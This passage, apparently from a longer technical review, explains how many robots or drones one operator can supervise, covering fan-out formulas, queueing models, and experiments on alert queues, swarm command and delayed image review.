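Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle, is neglect time / interaction time + 1. Neglect time is how long a robot can work alone, and interaction time is how long the operator then spends helping it. The ratio is the number of other robots the operator can help while one works alone, and the added one counts that robot. If a drone works for 600 seconds and then needs 60 seconds of help, the fan-out is 600/60 + 1 = 11. After helping the first drone, the operator spends a minute on each of the other ten and returns to the first as its ten minutes run out. A robot driven by hand has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is about one.

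A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator can ignore a slower robot for longer because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot also gets less done. A robot instructed in formal logic might run alone for hours and still require more of the operator's attention overall, because the instructions take so long to write.

### Corrections to the formula

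Neglect time is hard to measure. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random, gave them random goals and timed how long they kept making progress. These times were much longer than users actually left the robots alone. Videotapes showed that users saw dead ends coming and redirected robots early. Users also set shorter goals than necessary because they did not trust the robots to sort out small problems. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring activity time, which runs from one command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command.

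They also split interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and entering the command. Choosing a robot takes longer when there are more of them, and recalling what it was doing takes longer when the robots' situations differ. If these delays raised the interaction time in the drone example from 60 seconds to 75, the fan-out would drop from 11 to 9. A request that includes the drone's location, recent video and a specific question should shorten both steps.

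The formula also leaves out false alarms and assumes ideal switching between robots, as Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues noted in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010). Suppose each drone sends one unnecessary request for every genuine one, and both take a minute to deal with. The average time between requests then falls from 600 seconds to 300, and the fan-out is 6.

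Cummings and two co-authors had added waiting to the formula in 2003. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, describe three kinds:

- A robot may perform poorly during an interaction, while the operator works out what to do.
- It may wait in a queue because the operator knows it needs help but is busy elsewhere.
- It may wait because the operator has not noticed that it needs help.

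The corrected formula adds the second and third kinds to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 60 seconds on average, the result is 600/120 + 1 = 6.

Crandall and Cummings tested both versions with twelve people, who used two, four, six or eight simulated robots to bring objects out of a maze in eight minutes. To pick up an object, the participant had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something on video. The score was the number of objects recovered minus the number of robots still inside at the end. Teams of four to six robots scored best. With eight, participants recovered no more objects than with six and left more robots behind.

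Neither formula predicted this. The basic formula gives about 2.2 using the average times measured with two robots (Crandall and Cummings report 2.45) and 4.3 using those measured with eight. The robots were the same in both cases, but measured neglect time ended whenever the participant returned to a robot, and participants with only two robots returned sooner. The corrected formula varied less, from 1.6 to 1.8, but was further off, partly because it counts a robot's waiting time as operator time, even though the operator is helping other robots during that wait.

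Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, trace part of the problem to neglect time, which combines the robot's abilities with the operator's. Their model separates how long a robot can work by itself from how long its operator estimates it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit on fan-out, and achieved fan-out falls further below that limit as the gap between the estimate and the ability widens. In their study, the two most common earlier models overestimated fan-out, and the new one was more accurate. A follow-up, *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025), confirmed the improvement in a second test setting.

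Suppose a drone can work alone for 600 seconds, but its operator expects trouble after 300 and checks on it then. The operator can then handle only 300/60 + 1 = 6 drones. An operator who expects trouble after 900 seconds leaves each drone idle for 300 seconds. Requests from the drones would remove much of this guesswork, as long as the software detects the problems and the operator trusts it to do so.

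### The operator as a queue

Even with perfect estimates, a fan-out of 11 works only if the drones need help at different times. If two need help in the same minute, one has to wait, even if the operator was idle earlier.

A standard queueing model shows the effect. Each of *N* drones works for a random time, sends a request and stops until the operator has dealt with it. The operator handles one request at a time. Both times follow an exponential distribution, which means that a drone or an answer is equally likely to finish in any given second, however long it has already taken. Write NT for the average neglect time, IT for the average interaction time and *r* for IT/NT. The chance that the operator is free at a random moment is:

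P₀ = 1 / Σ [N! / (N − k)!] r^k, summed over k from 0 to N

Here *k* is the number of drones waiting or receiving help. The operator is busy for a fraction 1 − P₀ of the time, so each drone gets a turn once every N × IT / (1 − P₀) seconds. That cycle consists of the drone's working time, its wait and its service, which gives the average wait:

wait = N × IT / (1 − P₀) − NT − IT

With five drones, 600 seconds of work and 60 seconds of service, the sum is 1.773 and the operator is busy 44% of the time. The operator serves each drone once every 688 seconds, of which 660 are work and service and 28 are waiting.

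| Drones | Operator busy | Average wait before service | Drones working at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 28 seconds | 4.4 |
| 10 | 79% | 104 seconds | 7.9 |
| 11 | 84% | 129 seconds | 8.4 |
| 20 | 99.8% | 542 seconds | 10.0 |
| 100 | 100% | 89 minutes | 10.0 |

At the fan-out of 11, the average drone waits more than two minutes for one minute of help. Increasing the team from ten drones to twenty adds only about two working drones, and increasing it from twenty to a hundred adds almost none. The operator can send one drone a minute back to work, and each then works for ten minutes, so on average no more than ten can be working at once.

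Wait times vary widely. With ten drones, about 27% of requests get immediate attention, and the others wait about 143 seconds on average.

The maze experiment provides a rough check of the model. The table uses the times, in seconds, that Crandall and Cummings measured for each team size. The last two columns are calculated from these times.

| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Measured wait | Wait in the model | Operator busy |
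|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 74% |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 22.6 | 84% |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 38.7 | 90% |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 59.7 | 93% |

Queueing alone accounts for most of the measured wait, and operators' slowness to notice requests may explain much of the rest. Participants scored best when they were busy about 84% to 90% of the time. When they were busy 93% of the time, each robot spent half its time waiting. These percentages probably do not apply to long missions, since the sessions lasted only eight minutes and an operator cannot keep up that pace for a whole shift.

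Low utilization does not rule out waiting either. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load on a person who helps robots while they learn tasks by practice. It calculates from measurements on one robot that ten robots would keep the person busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but notes that these averages do not limit simultaneous alerts or waiting times. In the queueing model, about one in four requests on the most demanding task would arrive while the person was busy and then wait nearly a minute.

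Queueing also affects when a drone should ask for help. In the ravine example with a steady loss of 0.05 points per second, the operator's 4-point advantage made asking worthwhile only if the average reply took less than 80 seconds. In the drone example, replies take 79 seconds on average with four drones and 88 seconds with five, including the minute of service. If all five always ask, each would do slightly better by deciding alone. But if the others stop asking, the queue disappears and asking is worthwhile again. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) deals with this by modelling the operator as a balking queue, in which each robot decides whether to join the queue or carry on without help.

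Whether 11 drones are too many depends on whether the operator's time or the drones' time is scarcer. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes a person who demonstrates the difficult parts of tasks for a fleet of robot arms. To keep that person always busy, the number of robots must be at least one more than the ratio of the person's working rate to each robot's. This is the fan-out formula used as a minimum instead of a maximum. Robot arms can wait for the person without harm, but a drone waiting in the air uses up its battery.

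### Why people answer a smaller share in larger teams

A drone that stops and waits for an answer sends no new requests, which limits how many the operator receives. This limit doesn't apply when drones take default actions and keep flying.

Suppose each aircraft sends *q* requests an hour and the operators can answer *C* an hour between them. Once *N* aircraft send more requests than the operators can handle, the share that people answer is:

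share = C / (q × N)

With a fixed number of operators, the share of requests that reach them falls as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of aircraft. In the 80-munition simulation, about 20% of requests reached the two commanders. With 320 munitions, there would be four times as many requests, and the share would fall to about 5%. Getting back to 20% would take eight commanders, or software that sends a quarter as many requests per aircraft. Passing tokens would not help, because it reduces radio traffic but does not give the operators more time.

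Requests may not grow in exact proportion to team size. A larger team has more candidates for a hard-to-fill role, which should reduce the number of unfilled roles, but more aircraft over the same valley get in one another's way more often. The first effect could make the share of requests an operator can answer fall more slowly than 1/*N*, and the second could make it fall faster. The share would still fall unless requests per aircraft fell as fast as the team grew.

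### Four, eight and twelve search robots

Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, gave people 4, 8 or 12 robots in a realistic simulation of urban search and rescue. One group did the full task, directing the robots' paths and turning their cameras to look for victims. A second group only explored, and a third only operated the cameras to look for victims while the robots followed preset paths.

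In the full task, performance improved from four robots to eight and got worse from eight to twelve. Workload rose with every increase, and performance per robot fell. Lee and colleagues concluded that their results matched earlier signs that direct human control is limited to 8 to 12 robots. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that results in Olsen and Wood's simulated searches had levelled off at about eight robots, but it also reports tasks with no such plateau.

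*Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* gives the clearest indication, from the same comparison, of what went wrong with twelve robots. People doing the full task found only half as many victims as those who only searched with the cameras, but they explored about as much ground as those who only explored. This suggests that directing the robots' paths was the bottleneck. If software directed the paths, an operator would have more time to look for victims.

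Other experiments show the same pattern. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compares the largest number of vehicles that one person controlled effectively in each of nine studies. Operators controlled one or two vehicles when they handled much of the navigation or the mission themselves, four or five when software helped to navigate and they approved its mission decisions, and eight to twelve with more automation. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different tasks and Cummings and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards.

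### One commander and a hundred vehicles

In November 2021, one person supervised a swarm of more than a hundred vehicles at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The exercise was the last of six in OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight* describes the programme's aim as letting small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots in cities.

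Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) give an unqualified yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied two commanders who mostly took turns. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the mock town and the vehicles in it. Some vehicles were simulated. On 16 November, for example, the swarm consisted of 91 real vehicles, and 30 virtual ones joined later. Over the rest of the shift, the commander sent out 103 different vehicles, though not all at once.

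Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload on a scale of 0 to 100 from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Of 12,181 usable estimates over twelve shifts, 377 (about 3%) were 60 or higher, which counted as overload. None was low enough to count as underload.

The overload was concentrated in a few periods. During the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible, 16% of the estimates showed overload. After the visitors left, under 5% did. The longest unbroken period of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds the next day, while the team was struggling with a faulty radio network and the commander was trying to send orders to 30 simulated vehicles.

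Twelve robots were too many for the people in the search experiment because they had to keep directing each robot's path and camera. In OFFSET, the commander could start a prepared plan of eight group orders, such as surveying the outside of a building, and each order sent out several vehicles. A dispatcher program could choose nearby vehicles with suitable equipment. Vehicles that got in one another's way first tried to solve the problem themselves, and drones with low batteries flew home without being told. The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so a person recalling each drone would have to make more than five recalls a minute with eighty in the air. Oregon State University quotes Adams, who works there, comparing the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

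In the queueing model, if an operator supervises a hundred drones and takes one minute to answer each request, each drone can ask for help only once every 125 minutes to keep the operator's workload at 80%. Group orders avoid this limit because one answer serves many vehicles.

In the commanders' worst moments, the number of vehicles mattered less than the number that needed individual attention, which fits this explanation. One commander felt "red lined" when forced to keep giving explicit orders and unable to trust the software to choose the vehicles. In one early shift, the commander had to pick out simulated drones by hand because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew.

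The 3% figure is approximate. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task, which would hide any peaks. The noise meter failed often, and stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. Both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017 and used it for hours every week. A soldier with a few days' training might find the same swarm much harder to command.

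The "one person" count also leaves out the team members who changed batteries, watched for danger on the ground and carried a device that revived drones the exercise had put out of action. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), an account of an OFFSET swarm system, lists five human roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer who looked after the swarm's health, a field operations officer and field support staff. The trials show only that one person can give orders to a hundred vehicles while a team supports the operation.

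### Trials in 2026

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested six experienced drone pilots with 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The drones flew themselves. The pilots watched a miniature three-dimensional city through a headset and could reroute a drone or fly one by hand, for example when it lost its GPS position. Each session lasted seven minutes, with pauses in which the pilots answered questions about the mission from memory.

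| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points covered by the whole fleet (calculated) | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Larger fleets got more done, but the last five drones added only about half as much as the five before them. Some drones may have been running out of work, rather than being held back by the pilots, because there were only 532 points to inspect and the fleets of fifteen covered about 90% of them. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation, and it can have the same effect on the results as an overloaded operator.

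Awareness dropped earlier, between five and ten drones, when output per drone had barely changed. A team can therefore keep performing well after its operator has lost track of it, at least until something happens that the software cannot handle. The study had only six pilots, so the exact figures are uncertain. One licensed pilot said five drones would be comfortable in the real world, ten would be "pushing it", and fifteen was only for a simulator.

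The size of a team can also change during a mission, as drones fail, land to recharge or join from elsewhere. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people a series of seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 moving drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to name its colour. After a small drop in the number of drones, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same. After a small increase, they reported an equal or lower workload. Both effects faded with larger changes, but accuracy fell when the number rose by eight or more.

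Watching for a missing dot is much simpler than answering requests, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could often detect a real failure. Still, the results suggest that a system should not assume an operator has spare capacity as soon as a few drones land.

With fifteen drones, some of the FleetScape pilots stopped trying to improve the inspection and concentrated on keeping the drones safe. One left each drone on autopilot unless an alert showed a problem the drone could not solve. A pilot in an earlier round of testing suggested reporting only complex errors, which would make the operator's workload depend even more on how the software classifies errors.

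## Experiments on who directs the operator's attention

When several drones request help at once, an open queue shows the operator all the waiting requests and lets them choose which to handle first. A forced queue shows one request at a time, in an order the software sets.

Queueing theory offers good ordering rules, but they assume that the worker can switch between jobs without losing their place. A person who has been watching a ravine may need several seconds to make sense of a camera view from the far end of the valley. The "attention scheduling hypothesis", named by researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, is the idea that software can direct an operator to a particular robot without this loss. *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control* (2014), by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, brings together two experiments that tested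 it.

### The search task

Both experiments used wheeled robots in a simulated office building. The robots followed preset paths, and the participant's main job was to spot victims on the robots' cameras and mark them on a map. To mark a victim, the participant had to select the robot, find it on the map, work out which way its camera faced, estimate the victim's position and check that the victim was not already marked.

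The participant's secondary job was to rescue failed robots. A failed robot stayed still until the participant selected it and drove it manually to its next waypoint, where it resumed its path.

In the open queue, a panel listed every robot, green if it was working and yellow if it was in trouble, with a short description of the problem. In the forced queue, the panel displayed one failed robot, and the next appeared only after the participant had dealt with the first. Participants could press a "Dead" button to retire a robot that was beyond rescue so that it did not block the queue. They could also select a robot by clicking its camera picture, so the forced queue controlled which alert they saw but did not stop them from driving a different robot.

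### Experiment I: equal repairs

Experiment I had 31 participants, but a system crash lost one participant's data, leaving 30 for analysis. Each participant supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions: one without alarms, one with an open queue, and one with a forced first-in, first-out queue. All the failures were equally hard to repair, so the order of repairs should not have mattered, and the hypothesis was that the two queues would perform equally well.

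| Average per session | No alarms | Open queue | First in, first out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time from failures to selecting the robots | 1,210 s | 933 s | 1,120 s |
| Total time from victims appearing to selecting the robots | 1,559 s | 1,303 s | 1,548 s |
| Total neglect time | 1,629 s | 1,741 s | 1,887 s |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 14.9 s | 17.6 s | 16.0 s |

With the open queue, participants reached failed robots sooner than they did without alarms (p = 0.021). They also reached robots with a victim in view sooner than in either of the other conditions (p = 0.025 and 0.041). With the forced queue, they were not significantly faster than without alarms on either measure. *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011), the first report of the experiment, found that the displays made no difference to the area searched or the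 number of victims found. Overall workload did not differ significantly either.

The faster response probably saved too little time to affect the search. The open queue saved 277 of the six robots' combined 5,400 seconds in a 15-minute session, or about 5%. The evidence for the faster response is also fairly weak. Researchers who compare three conditions in pairs often require a p-value below 0.017 instead of 0.05, because each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive, and none of these differences meets that standard.

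The 2014 paper is inconsistent about the last row of the table. Its text gives the times shown here, with the open queue slowest, and calls this a reversal of the other results, but its summary table lists the open queue as faster than having no alarms. The text is more likely to be right because it gives the actual times. Lewis and colleagues used this measure to judge how well participants understood each robot's surroundings. If the text is right, people with the open queue reached victims sooner but then took almost three seconds longer to mark each one than they did without alarms.

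### Experiment II: shortest job first

Experiment II tested whether a better order could make a forced queue superior. Thirty people each supervised eight robots, which could fail in four ways. A robot might get stuck against an obstacle, respond to commands two or three seconds late, send a frozen camera picture, or stop updating its position on the map. In a pretest with ten other people, map failures took the longest to repair, while stuck robots and frozen cameras took the least time.

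One of the two forced queues again ran first in, first out. The other displayed the failure with the shortest expected repair time, a rule called shortest job first. If three robots need repairs of 20, 40 and 90 seconds, the operator works for 150 seconds in any order, but the order changes how long the robots are out of action. Starting with the shortest repair returns them to work after 20, 60 and 150 seconds, for a combined downtime of 230 seconds. Starting with the longest returns them after 90, 130 and 150 seconds, for a combined 370.

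The same reasoning applies to any list. If a long job comes directly before a short one, swapping them lets the short job finish earlier by the length of the long one and delays the long job only by the length of the short one. Every order except shortest first contains a pair worth swapping. When the queue never empties, the rule also gets the most jobs done in a fixed time, because the jobs left at the end are the long ones. Under the hypothesis, shortest job first should therefore perform best, unless people with the open queue were already following it.

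| Average per session | Open queue | First in, first out | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| Victims that appeared on camera but went unmarked | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| False or duplicate marks | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Distance the robots travelled | 321 m | 293 m | 310 m |
| Total time from selecting robots to marking victims | 389 s | 583 s | 478 s |

The order of repairs seemed to matter. Shortest job first resolved about 8% more failures than first in, first out, although the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Shortest job first did no better than the open queue, which beat first in, first out on both failures resolved (p = 0.003) and marking time (p = 0.002). Both of these open-queue results meet the stricter standard that Experiment I did not meet.

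Perhaps shortest job first did not win because participants could apply the rule themselves. The open panel showed each robot's problem, and participants had practised every kind of repair three times in training. The rule also covers only repairs, which were not the main job. With an open queue, a participant could pick a failed robot whose camera also showed a victim and deal with both in one visit, even if that repair was not the shortest. People in the pretest also worked on one assigned robot at a time, so the expected repair times did not account for the effort of switching between robots.

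Operators found about the same number of victims with all three displays, but they missed the most victims with the open queue. Lewis and colleagues suggest that watching the panel and choosing a robot left less attention for the cameras. Another possibility is that resolving more failures kept more robots moving, which brought more victims into view that operators could miss.

The researchers have drawn different conclusions from this experiment. In *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) concluded that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively, because shortest job first came close to the best result on almost every measure. Two years later, Lewis and colleagues wrote that the two experiments together failed to confirm the hypothesis. Sycara (2016), a co-author of both papers, repeated the positive conclusion in a conference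 talk. The data support a modest version of that conclusion, which is that a forced queue in a good order did little harm compared with an open one. The experiment gives no evidence that forcing the order worked better than letting people choose.

### Loss of choice or a clash of plans

Lewis and colleagues offered two explanations for the weak results of forced queues. One is that switching to a robot is harder for people who did not choose it. People who pick a robot from a list have already thought about where it is and what it was doing by the time they switch, which people who receive the next alert have to work out afterward. The other is that the software's order conflicted with what participants already planned to do, so they used it less.

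If forced switches are harder because they send people to unfamiliar places, they should cover longer distances. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this in *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots* by measuring the distance between each robot that participants selected and the one before it. In Experiment I, the average was 23.1 with the open queue and 22.7 with the forced one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Experiment II, the averages ranged from 42.6 with the open queue to 45.4 with first in, first out, and again did not differ significantly. These results do not support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that people may switch more effectively between nearby robots.

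The analysis cannot fully rule out an effect of unfamiliar surroundings. It counted every switch, including those participants made to look for victims, and these could hide a difference in the switches that alerts caused. Straight-line distance is also a rough guide to familiarity, because two robots on opposite sides of a wall can be close together but have completely different views.

Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, found more direct evidence that forced switches take longer. They used the maze task from the fan-out experiments. Their model divided the mission into eight one-minute periods and gave each a priority order for robots in different situations. With 24 possible orders per period, there were about 110 billion schedules, and a program searched for the best one. The model predicted that following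 the selected schedule with eight robots would raise the score by nearly three points.

Twelve people then tried three control modes. In manual mode, they chose each robot themselves. In guided mode, the display highlighted recommended robots, but people could ignore the advice. In automatic mode, they pressed a "Next" button and the software chose a robot, although they could turn off individual recommendations.

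The predicted gain did not appear. Scores in automatic mode were slightly lower than in the other two modes, but not significantly (p = 0.609). Each interaction also took about 1.6 seconds longer than in manual mode, apparently because people needed time to understand what was happening with a robot they had not chosen. The model had assumed that changing the order in which operators attended to robots would affect nothing else. When Crandall and colleagues put the longer interactions into the model, its predictions matched the results.

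Such a schedule can be fragile. A computer upgrade between studies unintentionally made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15 and made the model's original predictions unusable.

A delay of 1.6 seconds would be too short to explain the result of Experiment II by itself. Over 17 repairs, it adds up to 27 seconds, about half the average time between resolved failures, but operators resolved two fewer failures with the first-in, first-out queue than with the open queue. Experiment II also found no difference between displays in the time from selecting a failed robot to finishing its repair. A delay of a second or two would be hard to detect in that measure, but a much larger one should have been visible.

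People are not ideal schedulers either. In an earlier study of the same maze with 16 people, most participants with eight robots sent too many into the maze and lost some of them. Only three left the surplus robots idle. In the later experiment, choices in manual mode matched the model's recommendations about 50% of the time, compared with 30% for random choices. The software's better planning may therefore have roughly offset the time people lost to forced switches.

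Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) found evidence for a clash of plans in a separate experiment, *Attention allocation for human multi-robot control*. They gave 48 students six robots each. Half the students used an open queue and half used shortest job first. They analysed the students' clicks with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each click comes from an unobserved state. The model estimates how likely each kind of click is in each state and how likely a person is to move from one state to another.

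With the open queue and reliable alerts, the model had a state in which 62% of clicks were on the queue. Students typically selected a robot from the queue, drove it to its next waypoint, switched it back to automatic and returned to the queue. The model had no such state with shortest job first. Students tended to select robots from the camera pictures instead, and they clicked on the queue much less often (p < 0.001).

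This fits the idea that people bypass a queue that limits their choice, but clicks don't fully record attention. A student could read the single alert and then select the same robot from its camera picture. The researchers also interpreted the model's states as intentions, but these states are statistical groupings of clicks. Asking people why they skipped an alert would have been a more direct test.

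### Missed and false requests

Chien and colleagues also varied the share of failures that the software reported, which was 90% for half the students and 50% for the others. If a student did not notice an unreported failure, the robot stood still. In each condition, the six robots together passed 60 victims and had 24 failures if they completed their paths.

With the more reliable software, students resolved more failures (p = 0.018) and more victims came into view (p = 0.032), but the students marked a smaller share of the victims they could have seen (p = 0.019). Most of this drop occurred with the open queue, where frequent alerts apparently kept students making repairs instead of watching the cameras. With shortest job first, reliability made little difference, possibly because students who paid little attention to the queue would hardly notice what it left out.

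Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) gave an early account of this experiment in *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*. They took the similar performance of the two queues as confirmation that software can direct attention effectively. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the later click analysis, because a queue that people mostly ignored was not directing their attention. With only 12 students in each of the four groups, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

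For drones, the result means better fault reporting can weaken the search. If every aircraft accurately reports a weak radio or a drifting camera, the operators may keep all hundred flying but spend less time looking for hikers in the video. A designer can reduce this conflict by giving the two jobs to different people or letting software handle more of the faults.

Chien and colleagues left the study of false requests to later work. False requests could do more harm in a forced queue than in an open one, because an operator with an open queue can skip an alert that looks wrong, while one with a forced queue must clear it before seeing any later requests. A robot that fails to request help when it needs it never enters the queue, so no rule for ordering the queue can help it.

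Chen, Barnes and Kenny compared false alarms and misses in *Effects of unreliable automation and individual differences on supervisory control*. Participants managed four simulated ground robots with help from RoboLeader, a program that coordinated the robots and recommended route changes. RoboLeader was either 60% or 90% reliable, and its errors tended to be either false alarms or misses. The kind of error affected how well people detected targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. RoboLeader recommended routes rather than requesting help, but in both cases the operator must decide whether an alert deserves attention.

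### Reviewing footage later

Help requests compete with live video for the operator's attention, because a victim may appear on one robot's camera while the operator is repairing another robot. An image queue avoids this by saving the footage for the operator to review later. In *Scalable Target Detection for Large Robot Teams*, Wang, Kolling and colleagues built one for a simulated team of 12 ground robots.

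Their software stored every video frame with the robot's position and a laser scan of its surroundings. It then scored each image by how much area it showed that the operator had not already seen in earlier images. If three images show 60, 50 and 30 square metres, the first goes to the front of the queue. If 45 square metres of the second image overlap with the first, its score falls to 5, so the third image comes next.

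This removes a lot of repetition. After 15 minutes of exploration, the ten best images covered 70% of the area the robots had seen, and the best hundred covered 90%. An operator who spotted a possible victim could open other images from nearby positions to get a better view.

Thirty-two people used the image queue and live video, each for 15 minutes. They found about the same number of victims, 8.5 with the queue and 9.1 with live video. The queue reduced false marks from 2.4 to 1.0 per session and missed victims from 9.3 to 7.5, and participants reported a lower workload. They took manual control of a robot about five times per session with the queue and 21 times with live video.

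Participants missed fewer victims with the queue partly because fewer came into view, about 16 (found plus missed) compared with about 18 with live video. The share of victims they found rose only from 49% with live video to 53% with the queue. Some of the misses with the queue may not have been the participants' fault, because the software might never have shown them an image containing the victim.

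In *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams*, Brooks, Scerri and colleagues tested a version of the queue that also used automatic target recognition to choose images. Lewis, Wang and colleagues' review of five experiments on delayed viewing, *Asynchronous Displays for multi-UV Search Tasks*, reports that people again found similar numbers of victims and missed fewer with the queue. A group that also received cues pointing to the targets the software had recognized made more false marks and reported a higher workload than the group without cues.

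The review includes one experiment with aircraft. A program called SUAVE projected video from 11 simulated UAVs onto a three-dimensional model of the terrain, which 12 participants could inspect at their own pace. They marked more targets to within 50 metres than people watching live video (p = 0.003). At a limit of 100 metres, the number of targets marked was nearly the same for the two displays (5.7 and 5.5). SUAVE therefore helped people locate targets more accurately but not find more of them.

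The experiments did not find that a delayed display works better as the team grows. In principle it should, because the operator can look through the same number of images while the robots supply better ones. Doubling the number of UAVs to 22 had no effect on performance with SUAVE, even though participants always worked with the larger team last, when they had more practice. In an earlier experiment, people viewing still panoramas that ground robots took at chosen points found 5.4 victims with four robots, 5.5 with eight and 4.7 with twelve. With live video, the numbers were 4.8, 7.1 and 4.7.

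The displays also relied on victims staying where they are, so image queues suit immobile victims and fixed objects much better than moving ones. A hiker who walks at one metre per second can be 600 metres away when an operator sees a ten-minute-old image. The image is still a useful clue, but an aircraft has to search again before anyone can send a rescuer to the right place.

### Strain on operators

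Most of the experiments measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. Overall scores did not differ between the displays in Experiment I or II. In the 2018 experiment, students with reliable alerts reported a higher workload with the open queue than with shortest job first (p = 0.010). Crandall and colleagues used a simpler five-point scale and also found a lower workload when the software chose the robots.

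A forced queue may therefore make the work feel easier even when it does not improve results. This could help on a long shift, but sessions of 8 to 15 minutes are too short to show whether the queue delays fatigue.

The findings on frustration conflict. In Experiment II, the open queue frustrated people more than either forced queue did. In the maze experiment, many complained that they could not pick the robot they wanted. Eight of the twelve participants liked automatic mode least, and eight preferred guided mode. The difference may lie in how much freedom people kept. Participants in Experiment II could ignore the alert and click on a camera picture, while those in the maze experiment had to turn off a recommendation before they could get another. Guided mode helped people notice robots and still let them choose, although it didn't significantly raise their scores.

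### From ground robots to drones

The participants in the Pittsburgh queue experiments had never controlled robots and had only 15 to 20 minutes of training. Experienced drone operators might understand an unfamiliar camera view faster and lose less time to forced switches, but they might also have firmer plans and be more inclined to ignore the software. It is hard to predict which effect would be stronger without a test on trained operators.

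The failed robots could also wait for help without harm, but an aircraft in flight cannot wait safely for long. A drone repair that takes 90 seconds may be far more urgent than one that takes 20, yet shortest job first would leave the longer repair until last. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a forced queue might work better under severe time pressure, because people then tend to defer to automation, but their experiments did not test this. Greater deference in an emergency would also make a badly chosen order more dangerous.

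Two trials from 2026 address parts of the problem, but neither repeats the Pittsburgh comparison between an open and a forced queue. FleetScape used drones and experienced pilots, but it compared fleet sizes, not ways of ordering alerts. The outdoor trial with a four-legged robot compared ways of detecting trouble, but each person supervised only one robot, so requests never competed.

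## Choosing the next request and the person who gets it

Shortest job first returns stalled ground robots to work quickly, but it does not account for the default action a drone may take if nobody answers. For drones with default actions, a good order also depends on how soon the default takes effect and how much worse it is than an operator's answer.

Suppose three requests are waiting for one free operator. They arrived in the order shown, and no others will come. An answer is equally good at any time before the default.

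| Aircraft | Question | Time to answer | Time until default | Points lost if the default happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Should it leave the ravine? | 60 s | 110 s | 4 |
| 63 | Where should it go next? | 20 s | 300 s | 1 |
| 57 | Is the warm patch a person? | 45 s | 75 s | 9 |

Under first in, first out, the operator answers Aircraft 41 after 60 seconds and Aircraft 63 after 80. By then Aircraft 57 has treated the patch as a deer and flown on, and the team loses 9 points. Under shortest job first, the order is 63, 57, 41. The first two answers arrive in time, but the third would not arrive until 125 seconds, so Aircraft 41 takes its default and the team loses 4 points.

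A value-based rule ranks requests by the points at stake divided by the time an answer takes. Aircraft 57 scores 0.2 points per second, Aircraft 41 0.067 and Aircraft 63 0.05. If the operator answers them in that order, the answers come after 45, 105 and 125 seconds, and the team loses no points.

This rule can fail too. If the deadlines are swapped, so that Aircraft 41 has 75 seconds and Aircraft 57 has 110, the scores stay the same and the operator still starts with Aircraft 57. Aircraft 41 then misses its deadline and the team loses 4 points. Starting with Aircraft 41 would have saved all three aircraft.

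### Scoring the gain from help

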